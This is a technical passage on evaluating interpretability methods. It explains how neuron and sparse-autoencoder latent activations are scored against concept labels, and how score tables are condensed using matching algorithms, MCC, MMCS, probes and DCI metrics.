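The threshold can also be based on how the network uses the activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in their language model had most of their influence on later computation when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A threshold near those points captures the most influential activations, but it still limits the score for any concept that is much rarer or much more common than 3%.

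### Scoring positive and negative activations separately

When a neuron's positive and negative activations have different meanings, one can distort the score of the other. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on the 1% of texts about dogs, −1 on another 1% about tax law, and 0 on everything else. Its correlation with "dog" is 0.71. If its activation on the tax texts is −3 instead, the correlation falls to 0.32, although its response to dogs hasn't changed.

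The remedy is to replace the neuron with two units. One keeps the positive readings and sets the rest to zero. The other keeps the negative readings, flips their sign, and sets the rest to zero. Each then has a correlation of 1 with its own concept. In the neuron that Shone and Dunlap traced to the name "John", the negative activations added the name, and an automatically written description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

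Splitting a neuron into its positive and negative halves can lower its score when both signs represent the same concept. If a neuron goes from −1 for hostile reviews to 1 for friendly ones, each half covers only part of the scale, so the whole neuron is the better unit to score against a graded label like this. Splitting also doubles the number of candidates for each concept, which makes a good match by chance more likely.

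### Testing the measures

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested which of 18 measures can detect a wrong description of a unit. They first put 19 existing evaluation methods into a common form, called NeuronEval. Each method compares a list of the unit's activations with a list of the concept's labels, and each list has one entry per input. The methods differ in the measure, the source of the labels (such as annotators or another model), what counts as one input (an image, a pixel or a token) and the data set.

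One common method shows people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asks whether a description fits them. This measures the neuron's precision as a detector of the concept, because it checks only inputs on which the neuron fires. Oikarinen and colleagues call this recall because they treat the neuron's firing as the truth and the concept as the prediction. What they call precision is therefore the neuron's recall as a detector.

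They then took neurons with a known or best-fitting concept and damaged the labels in two ways.

- In the *Missing Labels Test*, they deleted each positive label with a probability of one half. This imitates a description that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats.
- In the *Extra Labels Test*, they turned randomly chosen negative labels into positive ones until there were about twice as many positives. This imitates a description that is too general, such as "animal" for a neuron that fires only on dogs.

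If the original labels fit the neuron, both changes make the fit worse, so a sound measure should give a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues passed a measure if the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in both tests. The measure had to do this with real neurons and with simulated ones that matched their concepts perfectly.

A perfect detector looks like unit G after half the labels are removed, because half its correct firings then count as false alarms. It looks like unit H after the number of labels doubles. A measure that scores either unit close to 1 will therefore fail.

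The real neurons came from eight settings. Four used the final layer or a late hidden layer of image networks trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a collection of scenes. Two used bird attributes as concepts; one of these tested the neurons of a concept bottleneck model, and the other tested linear probes on the image model CLIP. The last two used the output neurons of the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL for the 500 most common tokens.

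In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether a measure can find the right concept. They took units with known functions in ten settings, scored every unit against every concept, and used AUPRC to check whether the correct pairs ranked highest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. The table gives the averages, with precision and recall named as they would be for a detector.

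| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Finding the right concept | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 | pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 | pass |
| AUPRC, concept predicts firing | 96% | 99% | 0.84 | pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 | pass |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 | pass |
| AUPRC, unit predicts concept | 99% | 96% | 0.69 | borderline |
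| Recall | 46% | 100% | 0.80 | fail |
| AUROC, unit predicts concept | 53% | 100% | 0.76 | fail |
| AUROC, concept predicts firing | 95% | 59% | 0.77 | fail |
| Precision | 99% | 0% | 0.67 | fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 | fail |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | 0.09 | fail |

Rare concepts cause most of the failures. For a perfect simulated neuron, deleting half the labels lowers accuracy by half the base rate, which is 0.0005 for a concept present in 0.1% of inputs. F1 falls by a third and IoU by a half at any base rate. More measures passed on the bird attributes, which each appear in at least 5% of the photographs, than on the ImageNet classes, which each make up 0.1% of the images. AUROC with the unit as predictor detected the missing labels for every bird neuron but for only 21% of the final-layer neurons in the ImageNet network.

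The usual form of AUPRC, in which the unit predicts the concept, failed only for simulated neurons whose concept was present on about half the inputs. Doubling the number of positive labels then marks almost every input as positive, so precision is high whatever the unit does. This form of AUPRC is still a reasonable choice for rare concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test ordinary mutual information, but the values for G and H suggest that, if divided by the label's entropy, it would pass at a base rate of 1%.

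The result for Spearman correlation needs some caution. When tied values share their average rank, as is usual, Spearman and Pearson correlations are identical for two yes-or-no lists. Oikarinen and colleagues report very different results for the two measures on simulated yes-or-no data, so they must have ranked ties differently. The low maximum score on rare concepts is a problem even with average ranks.

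Some measures that passed on average also did poorly in particular settings. In the final layer of the Places365 network, F1 fell for only 57% of neurons when labels were missing. Correlation passed for at least 97% of neurons in every setting. F1 and IoU also had an advantage on the hidden neurons, because Oikarinen and colleagues chose the correct concept for those neurons using IoU. The experiment on finding the correct concept mostly used neurons trained to output the labels, and they warn that hidden neurons may behave differently.

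Uneven sampling of inputs can make even a good measure unreliable. OpenAI's 2023 project on automated neuron explanation computed correlations on samples that were half inputs that most strongly activated the neuron and half random inputs. On such samples, correlation detected the extra labels for only 60% of neurons, because the strongest activations are so over-represented that the score behaves much like precision. Weighting each input to undo the uneven sampling would fix this. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses such a correction to estimate how well a description fits across all inputs. Using this method to choose which inputs to show people cut the cost about 30-fold compared with uniform sampling.

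Oikarinen and colleagues recommend relying only on measures that pass both tests, and they found correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC the best overall. They prefer correlation to cosine similarity because cosine similarity depends on a neuron's average activation. When they added 1 to every activation of the bird neurons, cosine similarity's score for finding the right concept fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other measure's score changed. They stress that passing both tests is a minimum requirement and does not prove that a measure is good.

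A single score also cannot show what is wrong with a unit. G and H have almost the same correlation, but one fires on too much and the other on too little. Reporting precision and recall alongside the correlation shows this difference.

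## How are the pairwise scores turned into one number?

Scoring every unit against every concept gives a *score table*, with a row for each concept and a column for each unit. To compare networks, researchers usually condense this table into one number. The example below uses invented absolute correlations for three concepts and four units.

| Concept | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
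| B | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Five common methods give this table scores between 0.57 and 0.75.

| Method | Pairs it uses | Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal-match average over concepts | A–u1, B–u1, C–u4 | 0.75 | Does every concept have a unit that tracks it? |
| Maximal-match average over units | u1–A, u2–A, u3–C, u4–C | 0.65 | Does every unit track some labelled concept? |
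| Greedy pairing | A–u1, C–u4, B–u2 | 0.57 | How good is a quick one-to-one pairing? |
| Optimal one-to-one matching | A–u2, B–u1, C–u4 | 0.72 | Can every concept have a good unit of its own? |
| Soft matching | A, B and C each share two units | 0.61 | Do all the units, taken together, resemble all the concepts? |

### Averaging the best matches

The *maximal-match average* over concepts takes the largest score in each row and averages the results:

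(0.90 + 0.85 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.75

Unit u1 counts twice because it is the best match for both A and B. That is fine if we only want to know where to look for each concept. But if we want to change A without changing B, u1 is no use, and the average gives no sign of the problem. (A unit can have correlations of 0.90 and 0.85 with two concepts only if the concepts are correlated with each other, here at 0.54 or more.)

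The same average over units takes the largest score in each column:

(0.90 + 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.65

This average is lower partly because it includes u3, which no concept matches well. If u3 tracks something that nobody labelled, it scores poorly because the list of concepts is incomplete.

Adding units to a network can raise the average over concepts but never lower it, so larger networks have an advantage on that average. Adding concepts to the list has the same effect on the average over units, so a longer list gives any network an advantage there.

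Some researchers combine the two averages. *Extracting Conceptual Knowledge from Natural Language Text Using Maximum Likelihood Principle* (2019) compares concepts a program extracted from text with concepts experts supplied. It treats the average over the program's concepts as precision and the average over the experts' concepts as recall, and takes their harmonic mean. If units replace the program's concepts, the example has a precision of 0.65, a recall of 0.75 and a combined score of 0.70.

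Others square the correlations before averaging. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) does this for a network in which only some bottleneck neurons have labels to learn from. The experiment replaced more and more of the 112 labelled bird attributes with unlabelled neurons, and RMSE no longer accurately measured how well the network had learned the concepts. The average of the best squared correlations fell about as fast as in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, so the unlabelled neurons had mostly not learned the missing attributes. Squaring lowers the average of the three matches in the example from 0.75 to 0.59.

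Any average hides how the scores vary. Best matches of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.25 average 0.75, even though the network has learned two concepts perfectly and barely learned the third. A list or histogram of the individual scores shows this variation.

### Giving each concept its own unit

*One-to-one matching* uses each concept and each unit at most once. The quickest way to get one is *greedy pairing*: take the largest score in the table, cross out its row and column, and repeat. Here we first pair A with u1 at 0.90. The largest remaining score is 0.50, for C and u4. B can then do no better than u2, at 0.30:

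(0.90 + 0.50 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.57

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) pairs concepts and units this way, scoring each possible pair by how well the unit predicts the concept.

Greedy pairing gave u1 to A, which raised A's score by only 0.10 over u2 but lowered B's by 0.55. The greedy total is still at least half the best possible total, because each greedy pair can block at most two pairs of the best matching, one that uses its concept and one that uses its unit, and neither scores higher than the greedy pair. A cruder version goes through the concepts in list order and gives each its best remaining unit. Its score depends on that arbitrary order and is 0.57 if A comes first and 0.72 if B does.

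Finding the pairing with the highest total is known in mathematics as the *assignment problem*. There are only 24 pairings to check with three concepts and four units, but about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ with 20 of each.

A faster approach gives each unit a price. Each concept chooses the unit with the highest score after subtracting the price. When all the units are free, A and B both choose u1. If u1 costs 0.20, its net score for A is 0.70, so A switches to u2, which is free and scores 0.80. B stays with u1 at a net score of 0.65, and C chooses u4 at 0.50. The choices no longer clash, and the average of the original scores is

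(0.80 + 0.85 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.72

The prices also show that no other pairing has a higher total. Each concept is paired with the unit that gives its highest net score, so the net scores in any pairing add up to at most 0.80 + 0.65 + 0.50 = 1.95. Adding back the price of u1 gives at most 2.15, which this pairing reaches. The *Hungarian algorithm*, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, adjusts the prices until every concept can be paired with a different unit that gives its highest net score. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the table's size, so tables with thousands of units are manageable. Some papers call it the Munkres algorithm.

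The gap between the maximal-match average and the optimal one-to-one score shows how much the concepts compete for units, so it is useful to report both. In the example, the gap is only 0.03 because u2 scores nearly as high as u1 for A. If u2's score for A were 0.10 instead of 0.80, the maximal-match average would still be 0.75, but the one-to-one score would drop to 0.57.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared the two methods on real networks in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four image networks with the same AlexNet-based design from different random starting points, then correlated the units in each layer of one network with the units in the same layer of another. They called the maximal match a *semi-matching*, a term from graph theory. In the first layer, both methods gave most units the same partner, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse.

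As a possible explanation, Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces where the other uses five. One-to-one matching then leaves the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner, even though both networks represent faces. A low one-to-one score is therefore weak evidence that something is missing from a network.

Li and colleagues plotted the correlation of every matched pair instead of relying on averages. In the first layer, the best matches ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had a near-copy in the other network and others had nothing similar. Replacing correlation with mutual information changed little, with seven of the eight best pairs in that layer staying the same. They name the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm for the one-to-one matching, but its standard form finds as many pairs as possible and ignores their scores, so repeating the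 analysis requires an assignment solver instead.

### Sharing units fractionally

One-to-one matching leaves u3 without a concept, so adding a hundred more units like u3 would not change the score. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) proposes a score that counts every unit even when the two sides differ in number. Khosla and Williams designed it to compare two networks, but it works on any score table.

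*Soft matching* gives each concept an equal share of the total weight, here 1/3, and each unit an equal share, here 1/4. It then spreads the concepts' weight over the units to maximize the weighted sum of scores. This is an *optimal transport* problem. Each concept is like a warehouse that must ship a third of the goods, and each unit is like a shop that must receive a quarter. The table below gives the best plan, in twelfths of the total weight.

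| Concept | u1 | u2 | u3 | u4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Multiplying each weight by the matching correlation gives the score:

(1 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.20 + 1 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.50) / 12 = 0.61

B sends half its weight to u3, even though their score is only 0.20, because u3 must receive a quarter of the total weight. If there were as many units as concepts, splitting the weight would not raise the score, so soft matching would give the same score as optimal one-to-one matching.

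Khosla and Williams argue that semi-matching makes large networks look similar to everything. In their example, networks X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, and a third network, Z, has six units that match all of theirs. Semi-matching gives X and Y a similarity of 0, but gives each a perfect similarity of 1 with Z. A one-to-one matching that may leave units of the larger network unmatched has the same problem. Soft matching gives X and Z a score of 0.5, since only half of Z resembles X. It also gives the same score in both directions, whereas semi-matching gives different scores for X against Z and Z against X.

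This argument is convincing for two networks, where we want to account for all the units on both sides, but less so for a network and a list of labels, because nobody expects a few labels to cover everything a network represents. Suppose a network has 100 units, of which three match three concepts perfectly and the other 97 have no correlation with any of them. The maximal-match average over concepts and the one-to-one score are both 1, but the soft score is 0.03. The soft score never exceeds either maximal-match average, because each part of a concept's weight is matched at a score no higher than the concept's best, and the same is true for each unit. With few labels and many units, a soft score is low mainly because most units have no label.

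Soft matching between networks can test whether individual units are a natural way to divide up the activations. Khosla and Williams rotated the units of one image network into random mixtures, and its soft-matching score with another network fell as the rotation increased. The score fell whether the networks differed in their random starting points, design or training images. Units therefore match across networks more closely than they would if they were arbitrary mixtures.

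Two networks can encode the same features and still get a low matching score. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) give an example in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. If the features are uncorrelated, and each unit in one network follows a single feature while each unit in the other mixes *n* features equally, a matched pair has a correlation of 1/√*n*, or 0.58 for three features. They also trained pairs of small networks on the same 64 features and fitted a sparse autoencoder to each network. The autoencoders' latents matched each other much better than the neurons did when each network had 16 or 32 neurons, but less well when each had eight.

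### Why "MCC" can mean several things

The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) comes from *nonlinear independent component analysis*, which tries to recover independent signals that an unknown, curved function has mixed. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) generated 20 artificial signals whose strength changed over time and mixed them with a neural network. They trained a second network to identify the time window each data point came from, and extracted 20 estimated signals from its outputs.

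Their theory guaranteed recovery of each signal only up to a fixed function, in this case its absolute value. They therefore correlated the estimates with the absolute values of the true signals and averaged the absolute correlations. When the signals were mixed nonlinearly, their method scored much higher than the alternatives they tried. They do not specify how they paired the estimates with the signals.

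Later papers made one-to-one matching part of the definition. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) correlates every estimated signal with every true one, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation (the assignment problem), and averages the correlations of the matched pairs. For real images, where the true signals are unknown, it applies the same calculation to two networks trained from different random starting points. A high score then means that training produces similar units each time, but those units need not match any concept.

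*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses "MCC" for the maximal-match average over concepts, which lets the same unit serve for several concepts. In the example table, this MCC would be 0.75, while the MCC of *ICE-BeeM* would be 0.72. A matching called "one-to-one" can also allow reuse. Klotz and colleagues use the term because each attribute gets a single latent, but two attributes can get the same latent.

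Mueller and colleagues also averaged in two stages. They labelled sentences for four concepts (voice, tense, sentiment and subject area) and turned each value, such as "past" or "science", into a yes-or-no label. They averaged the best correlations within each concept, then across concepts. Each of the four subject areas therefore counts half as much as each of the two tenses. If both tenses scored 0.90 and all four subject areas scored 0.50, averaging these two concepts in two stages would give 0.70, while a plain average of the six scores would give 0.63.

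A paper can correlate units with a classifier's scores instead of the concept labels. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) trains a classifier for each of 27 concepts and matches sparse autoencoder latents one to one with the classifiers' raw scores. These scores are graded, which suits a latent that responds more strongly to clearer examples. But a latent can also score well by making the same mistakes as the classifier.

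Other variants handle curved relationships between units and factors. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) replaces Pearson correlation with Spearman correlation. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) first pairs units and factors by ordinary correlation. It then trains a small network on half the data to straighten each pair's relationship, and computes the final correlation on the other half. Because the pairing happens before the straightening, a unit with a strongly curved relationship to one factor may be paired with the wrong one.

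*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses the standard definition of MCC but misstates how it relates to *R*². It gives MCC ≤ *R* ≤ *R*², where *R* is the correlation between a true factor and the best weighted sum of all the units. The first inequality is correct, because the weighted sum can always use the matched unit alone. The second is reversed, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller. An MCC of 0.80 can therefore go with an *R*² of 0.70, even though the weighted sums fit slightly better than the matched units do.

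### Comparing directions instead of activations

Researchers who generate synthetic data know the true direction of every feature, so they can compare it with the directions a sparse autoencoder has learned for its latents. They usually measure the cosine of the angle between each pair of directions.

Researchers at the AI company Conjecture introduced the *mean max cosine similarity* (MMCS) in 2022, in an early experiment with sparse autoencoders on synthetic data. For each true feature, they took the largest cosine with any learned direction, and they averaged these values over the features:

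MMCS = average over true features of (largest cosine with any latent's direction)

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the maximal-match average over concepts, computed on directions instead of activations. It works when the numbers of latents and features differ, because it ignores any latent that is not the best match for a feature. For the same reason, it does not detect redundant latents, as the researchers acknowledged. They also calculated MMCS between a smaller and a larger dictionary to look for a suitable dictionary size when the true features are unknown.

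*SynthSAEBench* also compares directions but calls the result MCC. It takes absolute cosines between learned and true directions and matches the directions one to one with the Hungarian algorithm. The MCC of Mueller and colleagues uses correlations between activations and labels instead of directions.

The two kinds of score can disagree about the same latent. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction but fires on only half the inputs that contain its feature, like unit H in the dog photographs. Its cosine is 1, but if 1% of inputs contain the feature, the correlation between the latent's firing and the label is 0.71.

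The opposite error can arise when one concept includes another. Every golden retriever is a dog, so an autoencoder can use one latent to rebuild both features whenever the input shows a golden retriever. That latent may fire on golden retrievers and nothing else, so it correlates perfectly with the "golden retriever" label. But its direction is the sum of the "golden retriever" and "dog" directions. If these are at right angles and equally strong, its cosine with either one is only 0.71.

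A researcher who wants to find the inputs that contain a concept should rely on a latent's activations, because they show whether the latent detects the concept. The latent's direction shows what it adds to the reconstruction, so it matters more to someone who plans to add the concept to a model's activations.

The true directions in a real model are not known, so researchers have to estimate them. *SCoCCA* (2026) does this for the image model CLIP by averaging its activations over all the photographs in a class, after subtracting the overall average. It then matches learned directions to classes one to one by cosine similarity. An average over dog photographs also reflects grass, leads and anything else that often appears with dogs, so a high cosine similarity with it does not show that the learned direction represents the dog alone.

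### Dividing by the smaller count

When the numbers of units and concepts differ, one-to-one matching leaves some units or concepts unmatched, and the divisor determines whether these affect the score. *SynthSAEBench* adds up the cosines of the matched pairs and divides by the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller. This is the number of pairs, so unmatched latents or features do not affect the score.

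The standard version of the benchmark has 16,384 features, and the recommended autoencoder has 4,096 latents. Even with a perfect MCC of 1, that autoencoder would leave 12,288 features, three quarters of the total, without a matching latent. Dividing by the number of features instead of latents would lower its score to 0.25. The dictionary is deliberately small because autoencoders for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. If every autoencoder in a comparison has 4,096 latents, the choice of divisor does not affect their ranking, since all their scores are divided by the same number.

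Dividing by the smaller count can mislead when comparing autoencoders of different sizes. If we delete u3 and u4 from the example table, the best matching assigns u2 to A and u1 to B, leaving no unit for C. Dividing by the smaller count gives 1.65 / 2 = 0.83, up from 0.72 with all four units. The score rises because the network has lost its only units for C. Dividing by the number of concepts gives 1.65 / 3 = 0.55, which reflects the loss.

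If there are more units than concepts, the divisor is the number of concepts, so surplus units don't affect it. That is reasonable when the list of concepts is incomplete, but it also hides duplicate units. *SynthSAEBench* therefore also reports *uniqueness*, which is the number of different features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. In the example, u1 and u2 are closest to A, and u3 and u4 are closest to C, so uniqueness is 2/4 = 0.5. B is not the best match for any unit, although u1 tracks it at 0.85.

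Uniqueness does not measure coverage either. In the standard version of the benchmark, 4,096 latents that each follow a different feature would have a uniqueness of 1 while missing three quarters of the features. The benchmark's F1 score has the same limitation, because it pairs each latent with its closest feature and averages over latents. A paper can show coverage by reporting the share of features or concepts whose best match exceeds a stated threshold.

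### Matching first and scoring afterwards

Researchers can use one measure to choose the pairs and another to score them. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues did this for concept bottleneck models and similar networks in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025). Most of the networks were trained without concept labels, so nobody knew which output stood for which concept. Bortolotti and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest Pearson correlations, then calculated F1 for the paired concepts. F1 measures how often the predicted concepts are right, which is easier to interpret than a correlation.

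The measure used for matching still affects the result, because a poor one can produce poor pairs. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) matches yes-or-no descriptions of texts by overlap, the number of texts for which both descriptions are true, and then calculates F1 for each pair. Overlap favours broad descriptions. Among the 10,000 photographs, of which 100 show a dog, a unit that fires on every photograph has an overlap of 100 with "dog". Unit H, which fires on 50 dogs and nothing else, has an overlap of 50. If only these two units were available, matching by overlap would pair "dog" with the first, which has an F1 of 0.02, instead of H, which has an F1 of 0.67.

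The precaution *Net2Vec* took against lucky choices also works for matching. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) finds the matching on half the samples and reports the MCC on the other half.

A matching algorithm returns the best available pairs even if no unit has learned the concepts, so the pairing alone is not evidence that the units correspond to the concepts. In one task that Bortolotti and colleagues used, a network sees two handwritten digits and has to decide whether their sum is odd or even. It can do this by recording only whether each digit is odd. One model reached an F1 of 0.99 for the answer, but its F1 for the digits was 0.07 after the best possible matching. When Bortolotti and colleagues then fed the true digits into the model's final layer, in the order given by the matching, the F1 for the answer was 0.50, about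 what guessing would achieve.

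## What if a concept is split over several units, or a unit mixes several concepts?

Suppose 20% of a set of photographs contain a dog. One unit fires on half of the dog photographs, another fires on the other half, and neither fires on anything else. Each unit's correlation with the dog label is 0.67, but their sum has a correlation of 1. If ten units split the dog photographs equally, each unit's correlation falls to 0.29, although their sum still matches the label perfectly. In general, when *n* units split a concept with base rate *p* equally and without overlap, each has a correlation of √((1 − *p*)/(*n* − *p*)).

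A network that has learned only half the concept could get the same score as the network with two units. If one unit fires on half the dog photographs and no unit responds to the rest, the best correlation is again 0.67. The maximal-match average and one-to-one matching use one unit per concept, so their scores cannot distinguish a split concept from a poorly learned one.

### Adding units one at a time

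A *k-sparse probe* is a classifier that predicts a concept from only *k* units. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues introduced the method in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes one way to choose the units. A researcher trains a logistic regression on all the units, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the *k* units with the largest weights. The researcher then trains a new logistic regression on those units alone. Repeating this for larger *k* gives a curve that distinguishes the three cases above. The table gives the highest correlation with the dog label that a weighted sum of *k* units can reach.

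| Units used | Two units share the concept | Ten units share it | One unit has half, the rest is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The final height of the curve shows how well the units together predict the concept, and the point where it levels off shows how many units are needed. The *R*² from all units together is the square of the final height, so it is 1 in the first two cases and 0.44 in the third. In the autoencoders that Mueller and colleagues tested, the curves generally levelled off at about ten latents.

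Many papers plot accuracy instead of correlation, which makes a split harder to see when the concept is rare. If 20% of the inputs contain a dog, always answering "no dog" is 80% accurate, and using one of the ten units raises this only to 82%. As with single units, the test inputs should be different from those used to choose the units.

A rising curve does not prove that the concept is split. In the table of six sentences, the probe needs both D and A to detect "question", but A carries no information about questions. The probe uses A only to cancel the past-tense part of D.

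Sparse autoencoders also split concepts in a way that the curve can miss. A latent for the word "lion" can supply the information that the word begins with L, just as the golden-retriever latent described earlier also rebuilds the "dog" feature. The autoencoder then leaves its latent for L off, which is called *feature absorption*. Adding the "lion" latent barely improves a probe for words beginning with L, because "lion" is only one such word.

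*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, measures absorption on this first-letter task. It finds the main latents for each letter with probes of up to ten latents, and *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the threshold for counting further latents as part of a split as 0.03. The benchmark then looks for words on which the main latents fail but a probe trained on the model's own activations succeeds. Each latent contributes its activation times the part of its direction that lies along the probe's direction. The absorption score for a word is

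(contribution of absorbing latents) / (contribution of absorbing latents + contribution of main latents)

If the "lion" latent contributes 3 and the L latent contributes 1, the score is 0.75. Words without absorption count as 0 in the average. The calculation needs a good probe direction for the concept, so any errors in the probe affect the score.

Whether a split is a fault depends on the purpose. *Feature Hedging* (2025) treats even an interpretable split as a fault, arguing that an autoencoder should be able to represent general concepts. But someone who only wants to find dog photographs can add the relevant latents together without losing anything.

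### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

The curve covers one concept at a time, so it cannot show whether a unit also represents other concepts. Eastwood and Williams proposed three scores, now known as *DCI*, that cover both problems. *Disentanglement* is high if each unit represents only one concept, *completeness* is high if each concept needs only one unit, and *informativeness* measures how well the units together predict the concepts. The scores are calculated as follows for *N* units and *K* concepts.

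1. Train a predictor for each concept, using all the units as inputs.
2. Record the importance of every unit *i* for every concept *j*. In a linear regression, this is the size of the unit's weight after giving all the units the same spread. In a random forest, it is the share of the trees' splits that use the unit. Scale the importances *R*ᵢⱼ so that they add up to 1 for each concept.
3. For each unit, divide its importances by their total to get shares *P*ᵢⱼ. The unit's disentanglement is 1 + Σⱼ *P*ᵢⱼ log *P*ᵢⱼ, with logarithms to base *K*. This is 1 minus the entropy of the shares.
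4. Average over units, weighting each by its share of all the importance in the table. Units that no predictor uses then have no effect.
5. For each concept, completeness is 1 + Σᵢ *R*ᵢⱼ log *R*ᵢⱼ, with logarithms to base *N*. Average over concepts.
6. Measure how well the predictors do. Eastwood and Williams report the error, so a low value is good. Later papers usually subtract the error from 1.

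The six sentences are too few for a real test, but they show the arithmetic. Linear regression predicts all three labels perfectly and gives these importances.

| Unit | Past tense | Dog | Question | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (past tense, sign flipped) | 1.00 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| B (dogs in statements) | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 1 |
| C (dogs in questions) | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 1 |
| D (past tense plus question) | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 1 |
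| Completeness | 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | |

The averages are 0.74 for disentanglement and 0.67 for completeness. The low completeness of "dog" correctly reflects the split between B and C, but the disentanglement scores are misleading. D responds to two concepts and gets a perfect 1, while A responds only to the past tense and gets 0.45. This happens because the regression can predict the past tense perfectly from A without using D, but it must also use A to subtract the past-tense signal from D when predicting D's other concept. The importances measure which units the predictor uses, and these can differ from the units that respond to the concept.

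The base of the logarithm keeps the scores between 0 and 1, but it also makes completeness depend on the size of the network. A concept shared equally by ten units has a completeness of 0 if the network has only those ten. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the same split has a completeness of 0.76, even if the other 16,374 latents never fire. Completeness scores are therefore hard to compare between dictionaries of different sizes. Disentanglement depends on the number of labelled concepts in the same way.

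The scores also depend on the choice of predictor. In the teapot experiment, switching from linear regression to random forests raised the variational autoencoder's disentanglement from 0.67 to 0.86 and its completeness from 0.62 to 0.75.

### How much work does the predictor do?

A powerful predictor can find a concept that the units do not represent in any simple form. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) showed this in *DCI-ES* with photographs of a robot arm labelled with seven factors, such as the object's colour and the camera's height. They treated the raw pixels as the units, and a neural network with two hidden layers predicted the factors from them with an informativeness of 0.99. High informativeness with a strong predictor is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a concept. Training the same predictor on the network's inputs gives a useful baseline.

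Eastwood and colleagues add a score called *explicitness*, which measures how complex a predictor has to be. They train predictors of increasing capacity, such as decision trees of increasing depth, and plot the error against capacity. The score uses the area between this curve and the lowest error it reaches:

explicitness = 1 − area / (½ × range of capacities × (baseline error − best possible error))

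Suppose a constant guess has an error of 0.25, the best possible error is 0, and trees of depth 1 to 5 have errors of 0.20, 0.10, 0, 0 and 0. The area is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20 and the divisor is ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.50, so the explicitness is 1 − 0.20/0.50 = 0.60. If trees of depth 1 already had no error, the explicitness would be 1.

Units with no information about the concept also get an explicitness of 1, because the error never falls below its starting value, which makes the area zero. Explicitness is therefore meaningful only when informativeness is high.

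In one test, Eastwood and colleagues used weighted sums of the true factors as units, with every factor spread almost evenly over all the units. Disentanglement and completeness should then be 0, while informativeness and explicitness should be 1, because a linear predictor can undo the mixing. With linear and neural-network predictors, they measured 0.13 for disentanglement, 0.22 for completeness, and 1.0 for both informativeness and explicitness. With random forests, which split on one unit at a time, explicitness fell to 0.72, so this score depends on the type of predictor used.

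Across 30 trained networks, explicitness had a correlation of 0.96 with the performance of linear predictors on 14 further tasks, much higher than disentanglement or completeness did. But the tasks were to predict either a weighted sum of the factors or whether a factor was above its median. Linear predictors will almost inevitably do well on such tasks when the factors are easy to read from the units.

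These scores can depend heavily on the predictor. Raw pixels scored 0.22 for disentanglement with neural networks and 0.84 with random forests. A network trained to separate the factors scored only 0.39 with random forests. One possible reason for the pixels' high score is that a pixel in the corner of the picture helps to predict the background colour and little else. Larger sets of units also tend to be more informative and more explicit, so Eastwood and colleagues recommend reporting the number of units as well.

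Together, the four scores can reveal more than a mean correlation coefficient. Suppose there are as many units as concepts and the measure of importance is suitable. If disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1, each unit is a reversible function of one concept. If explicitness, measured starting from linear predictors, is also 1, the units equal the concepts up to order, scale and sign. If only informativeness and explicitness are 1, the units may be any reversible linear mixture of the concepts.

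### Scores based on mutual information

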